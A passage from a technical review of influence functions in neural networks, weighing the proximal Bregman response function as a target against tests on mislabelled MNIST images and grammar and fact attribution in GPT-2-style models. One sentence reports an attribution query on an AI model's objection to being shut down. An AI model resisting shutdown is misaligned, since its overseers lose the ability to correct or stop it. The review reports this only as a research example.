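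A score that matches the PBRF perfectly may not help someone who needs to know what retraining would do, and a crude score that misses the PBRF badly may still pick out useful data. Bae and colleagues defend the usefulness of scores that match the PBRF by pointing out that the uses that motivated influence functions typically don't rely on exact leave-one-out retraining. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using $\beta$-divergences* (2026) says the PBRF addresses many practical concerns, such as finding mislabelled observations, but that there is no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

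### Agreement is partly built in

Critics can object that Bae and colleagues derived the target from the estimator. The damped formula is the exact slope of the PBRF, but this kind of exactness is easy to get. Take any symmetric positive definite matrix $M$ and define

$$\theta_M(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^s)^\top M(\theta-\theta^s).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the solution is $\theta^s$, and its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is $-M^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$. If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the formula that the gradient dot product is based on. An advocate of gradient dot products could therefore propose this response function as the true target and report excellent agreement for small $\epsilon$.

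So being the exact slope of some response recommends a formula only if there is a reason to care about that response. There is a reason to care about the PBRF, because it penalizes changes in the network's predictions, which matter to the people who use the network. With $M = I$, the penalty applies only to changes in the weights, which hardly anyone cares about for their own sake.

Defenders of the PBRF can also reply that the formula gives only the PBRF's slope, and the PBRF is curved, so an estimate can differ from it. The earlier network with output $\theta^2$, a single training target of 4 and $\theta^s = 1$ shows the size of this error. The table gives the change in $\theta$ when the example gets extra weight.

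| Extra weight $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Change under the PBRF | Change from the formula | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0147 | 0.0150 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.150 | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.581 | 1.500 | 158% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0426 | 0.0429 | 0.6% |

Agreement at a tiny weight shows little more than that the calculus is correct, and the formula can fail when the weight is large. The formula also misses part of the response in real tests. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, a corrected estimator predicted changes under the PBRF with a higher $R^2$ than the usual sum of scores. Estimators such as EK-FAC can be wrong at any weight because they distort $G$.

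The PBRF is therefore a good test of whether someone has computed influence accurately. But the objection still counts against the stronger conclusion that influence functions work in deep networks because they agree with the PBRF. That conclusion needs evidence independent of the formula, such as retraining results.

### The damping constant changes the answer

People often choose $\lambda$ to make the computation easier. That is a sensible engineering reason, but $\lambda$ is also part of the definition of the PBRF, so this choice defines the PBRF without regard to what the user wants to know.

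As the last row of the table shows, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cuts the error from 17% to below 1%, but it also shrinks the response to a third of its size. We can't use agreement with the PBRF to choose $\lambda$, because tuning for the best agreement would mean raising $\lambda$ until the scores were scaled gradient dot products.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose $G$ has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the measurement has a gradient of 1 in both. Example A has a gradient of 1 in the high-curvature direction only, and example B has a gradient of 0.05 in the low-curvature direction only.

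| $\lambda$ | Size of A's score | Size of B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 4.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

B goes from over four times as influential as A to half as influential. The two rankings differ in how freely the network can move in a direction that its predictions on the training data barely constrain, and neither ranking contains any error.

One reply is that $\lambda$ can be interpreted through the approximate relation $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $K$ is a number of training steps. This is useful to someone who plans to continue training. It is less useful for explaining an output, because there is no number of steps to use for $K$.

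Another option is to compute the scores for several values of $\lambda$ and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them. With EK-FAC this adds little computation, since each new $\lambda$ is like one more query in the batch that shares the training gradients. For a task with known answers, one can also choose the $\lambda$ that does best. Someone checking labels could deliberately corrupt some and see which $\lambda$ gives scores that help find them fastest. Performance at the task would then justify using the scores, and agreement with the PBRF would matter much less.

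### What a local response leaves out

Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of circuits, and an extreme case shows why. Suppose a network with squared-error loss learned a rule from 1,000 examples and now fits all of them exactly. The loss on each example has zero gradient, so the example's influence on any measurement is zero.

The PBRF gives the same result even if we remove all 1,000 at once, because removing perfectly fitted examples leaves the network at $\theta^s$. But a network trained without these examples might never have learned the rule. A better solver wouldn't help, because the estimate already matches the PBRF exactly. Language models rarely predict text perfectly, so their gradients don't vanish like this, but a weaker version of the problem could affect anything that a model learned early and now does easily.

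Defenders can reply that many uses don't require the history of training. Quinzan and colleagues, for example, can look for contaminated prompts without knowing how the model learned to write code. Someone who wants to adjust a deployed model with a few extra examples, while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone, is asking about a local response.

The weaker reply, that people often need only a ranking, isn't enough by itself. In the extreme case, the 1,000 examples from which the model learned the rule all score zero, so they rank below any example with a positive score. A ranking helps if the examples that matter most under the PBRF also matter most for the task. This has to be tested, and the answer could differ from one use to the next.

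### Finding mislabelled examples

Bae and colleagues tested the PBRF directly on one practical task. They took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10% of the images, and trained an MLP with two hidden layers. They then ranked the images by self-influence, the effect of removing an image on the network's loss on that same image. A network probably fits a wrong label only because that label was in the training data, so removing the image should raise the loss a lot.

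Inspecting 20% of the data in order of the PBRF's self-influence scores could find over 80% of the mislabelled images. Out of 6,000 images with about 600 errors, 1,200 checks would find more than 480 errors, compared with about 120 for random inspection. The 80% figure comes from optimizing the PBO itself, but Bae and colleagues report that influence estimates closely match these scores and also find more errors than random inspection.

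But random inspection was the only baseline, and it is an easy one to beat. A network often has a high loss on a wrong label, so one could simply check the images with the highest training loss, which needs no gradients or curvature. The comparison matters because self-influence already contains the loss. For squared error with a single output, the gradient of an example is its residual $r$ times its Jacobian $J$, and the estimated self-influence is

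$$\frac{r^2}{N}\, J(G+\lambda I)^{-1}J^\top.$$

The first factor is proportional to the loss. The rest measures how easily the network can change its prediction on this example without disturbing its other predictions, which tends to be easier for unusual examples. It isn't obvious that including this helps, because it could move an unusual image with a correct label up the list and an ordinary-looking image with a wrong label down.

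Koh and Liang compared self-influence with training loss in their spam experiment, and self-influence needed fewer checks to find the wrong labels. But their model was a logistic regression, so we still don't know how much the curvature adds for deep networks. The MNIST test shows that the PBRF is useful for finding wrong labels, but not that it is better than much simpler methods.

### Finding the training data behind a behaviour

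For language models, people mostly want influence scores to explain where an output came from. The top-ranked texts often look relevant. For Grosse and colleagues' 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the gradient dot product had no noticeable connection to it. When the query was an AI assistant's objection to being shut down, the top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model included a science-fiction scene with the computer Hal and a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert. These results are suggestive, but Basu and colleagues' kit fox case shows that scores can fail a retraining test even when the top examples look convincing.

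Sindlinger and colleagues designed a more controlled test. They pick a property, such as a grammatical construction, and split the training corpus into sentences that have it and sentences that don't. They train one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. Both models start from the same initialization, but the order of the training data is chosen independently for each.

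For each test item, they check that the full model prefers the correct sentence to every incorrect alternative and that the reduced model doesn't. If so, the removed sentences probably taught the model to prefer the correct one. They then compute influence scores in the full model and count how many of the ten top-ranked sentences have the property.

The models use the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared three ways of handling curvature:

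- GradSim ignores curvature and compares gradients directly.
- TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients of both the training sentences and the queries.
- K-FAC uses the Kronecker factors described earlier. The researchers left out the eigenvalue correction because it didn't clearly improve their results.

They used BM25 as a baseline. It is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight, and it doesn't use the model. To save computation, all the methods searched a sample of five million sentences. For the tests on facts, they added the relevant sentences for each fact to the sample.

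### Results for grammar

A check confirmed that the removed sentences mattered for most of the grammatical constructions. Without the relevant sentences, the largest model's accuracy on negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation) fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was the "there are" construction, which the larger models still handled well after filtering, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

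The main ranking ordered training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct test sentence and on the incorrect one. These are the best results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Construction | Correct and incorrect sentences | Share of the top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
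| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Wh-islands | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions and GradSim was the weakest overall, so modelling the curvature seems to help. BM25 probably got a perfect score on reflexives because the test is easy. The two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so a word search returns sentences containing "himself".

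The comparison with an incorrect sentence also makes the task easier than real attribution, where someone usually has only the model's output. When the researchers ranked by influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for "there" and wh-islands, but the comparison was essential for negative polarity items and reflexives.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The share of sentences offering such partial evidence varied with the construction and the amount of training.

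### Results for facts

For facts, the property was a pair of related entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The researchers took 7,731 facts from the BEAR benchmark and kept those whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training data. This left 601 facts for the main corpus and 3,221 for a second model trained on Wikipedia. They then removed sentences that mentioned both entities of a fact the model had learned, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common.

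Removing all this text lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% on the main corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. Only 52 facts for the main corpus and 261 for Wikipedia met the requirement that the full model could recall them and the reduced model couldn't. For these facts, at most 35% and 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences, respectively, mentioned both entities. TrackStar did best, closely followed by K-FAC, and BM25 did worse than either.

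BM25's poor result comes partly from the ranking method. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels the words they share, so BM25 can't rank sentences higher for also mentioning Paris. Its result improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

The facts themselves are also a weak test. A net drop of 3.7 percentage points on 601 facts is about 22 facts, so if the full model got 52 right that the reduced model got wrong, the reduced model must have got about 30 right that the full model got wrong. The same calculation gives about 160 for Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model trained on few mentions of Warsaw is less likely to name it as the Czech capital. But they trained each model only once, with different data orders, so chance could explain some of the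 gains and losses. If a model lost a fact by chance, we shouldn't expect the removed sentences to rank highest.

Influence scores also had mediocre results in other tests of fact retrieval. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues (2025) found TrackStar worse than BM25 at retrieving texts that entail a given fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found a text supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

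These results matter if someone wants a citation for a model's claim, and a search engine may be the better tool for that. They are weaker evidence about influence, because a text can affect an answer without stating it. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities. Such sentences could make the right answer more likely just by making the name familiar.

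### Removing the top-ranked sentences

Dai and colleagues provide good evidence that sentences without the target property can matter a lot. They examined the 60,000 most influential sentences for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. Fewer than 19% of these sentences contained the phenomenon in 14 cases, and 34% did in the other. Most of these selections would look like failures under a test like Sindlinger and colleagues'.

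Yet removing high-scoring sentences that lacked the phenomenon, and then retraining from scratch, lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing these high-scoring sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences that did contain the phenomenon. The second comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the highest-scoring indirect evidence against random direct evidence, but it still shows that whether a sentence contains the phenomenon isn't a reliable measure of how much it matters.

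Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by only 0.3. So the sentences found using the scores helped with specific phenomena, not just with grammar in general.

This is the strongest case here for the usefulness of influence scores in language models, because the researchers computed the scores without retraining. But the models had only about 67 million parameters, and some of the largest drops came from phenomena that the original models hadn't learned well. The experiment also tested large groups, so it doesn't show that any single sentence's score is accurate.

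### Three places where a failure could arise

None of these language-model tests measured the PBRF, so their results neither confirm nor refute it as a target. If the scores miss the sentences a model learned a behaviour from, the problem could be the target, the estimate or the measurement.

If the PBRF itself gives those sentences little influence, as with the 1,000 perfectly fitted examples, the problem lies in the target. But the scores in these tests also differ from a plain estimate of the PBRF, because Sindlinger and colleagues rescale them to depend on a gradient's direction and not its length. This can change the ranking, as can Dai and colleagues' normalization.

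This may explain one of the odder results for facts. On Wikipedia, 22% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In a fragment this short, the city's name can make up much of the gradient, and rescaling makes that gradient as long as a full sentence's. The researchers attribute this result to the rescaling. The PBRF might rank these fragments much lower.

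The researchers also compress the gradients before comparing them and fit K-FAC to the compressed versions. If the compression is linear, the scores correspond to a PBO in which the parameters can move only in as many directions as the compressed gradient has entries. TrackStar is further from the PBRF because its curvature estimate includes query gradients, whereas the PBO penalizes changes in predictions only on the training data.

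The measurement can fail even if the target and the estimate are both sound. Most studies measure the loss on a query, which depends on more than the trait of interest. If a model answers a medical question rudely, the loss on its answer depends on its medical vocabulary as well as its tone, so the top-ranked texts could be about medicine. *Concept Influence* (2026), by Kowal and colleagues, addresses this problem with a measurement based on the target concept. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, this finds examples of the trait more directly than the usual loss, which finds examples related to generic concepts in the query. Li and colleagues' label-checking results also changed a lot with the measurement.

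We could separate these explanations with the smallest of Sindlinger and colleagues' models. We would take a few hundred sentences, half of them with the property, and for each one minimize the PBO with extra weight on that sentence and record how the model's preference for the correct test sentence changes. If the sentences with the property rank much higher under the PBRF than under the influence scores, the scores are a poor estimate of the PBRF. If they rank low under the PBRF as well, we could try a different measurement, which requires no new optimization. If they still rank low, but retraining without them removes the behaviour, the PBRF is the wrong target.

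### Which uses the PBRF fits

Data selection is harder to classify than the other uses because it covers two tasks. One task is choosing examples for a short round of further training that should leave most of the model's behaviour intact. The PBRF with a positive $\epsilon$ roughly describes this kind of training, though the best $\lambda$ depends on how long the training will be. The other task is filtering a corpus before training a new model from scratch. The new model has no existing predictions to stay close to, so the PBRF is at best a stand-in, and methods that follow the training run are a closer match.

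Requests to delete a record raise a similar issue, because the PBRF describes a model kept close to the one trained on that record.

| Use | What the user wants to know | Does the PBRF ask the right question? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking labels | Which labels does the network fit only because it saw them? | Yes, and a rough ranking is enough | Bae and colleagues found over 80% of errors in 20% of the data, but compared only with random inspection |
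| Explaining an output | Which examples support this output in the present model? | Yes, for a stated $\lambda$ and a suitable measurement | Sindlinger and colleagues had good results for some grammar and weak ones for facts |
| Explaining how a model learned something | Which examples led to this ability during training? | No, because the response starts from the finished model | No direct test; an example that the model now fits perfectly gets a score of zero |
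| Predicting the effect of removing data | What would a model trained without the data do? | No, except where the local response happens to match retraining | Poor for single examples in deep networks; Dai and colleagues had good results for large groups |
| Selecting data for further training | Which examples would improve this model without changing much else? | Roughly, if the training is short | None of these experiments tested it |
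| Selecting data for a new model | Which examples would produce the best model from scratch? | No | Dai and colleagues show that the scores can still find sentences that matter |
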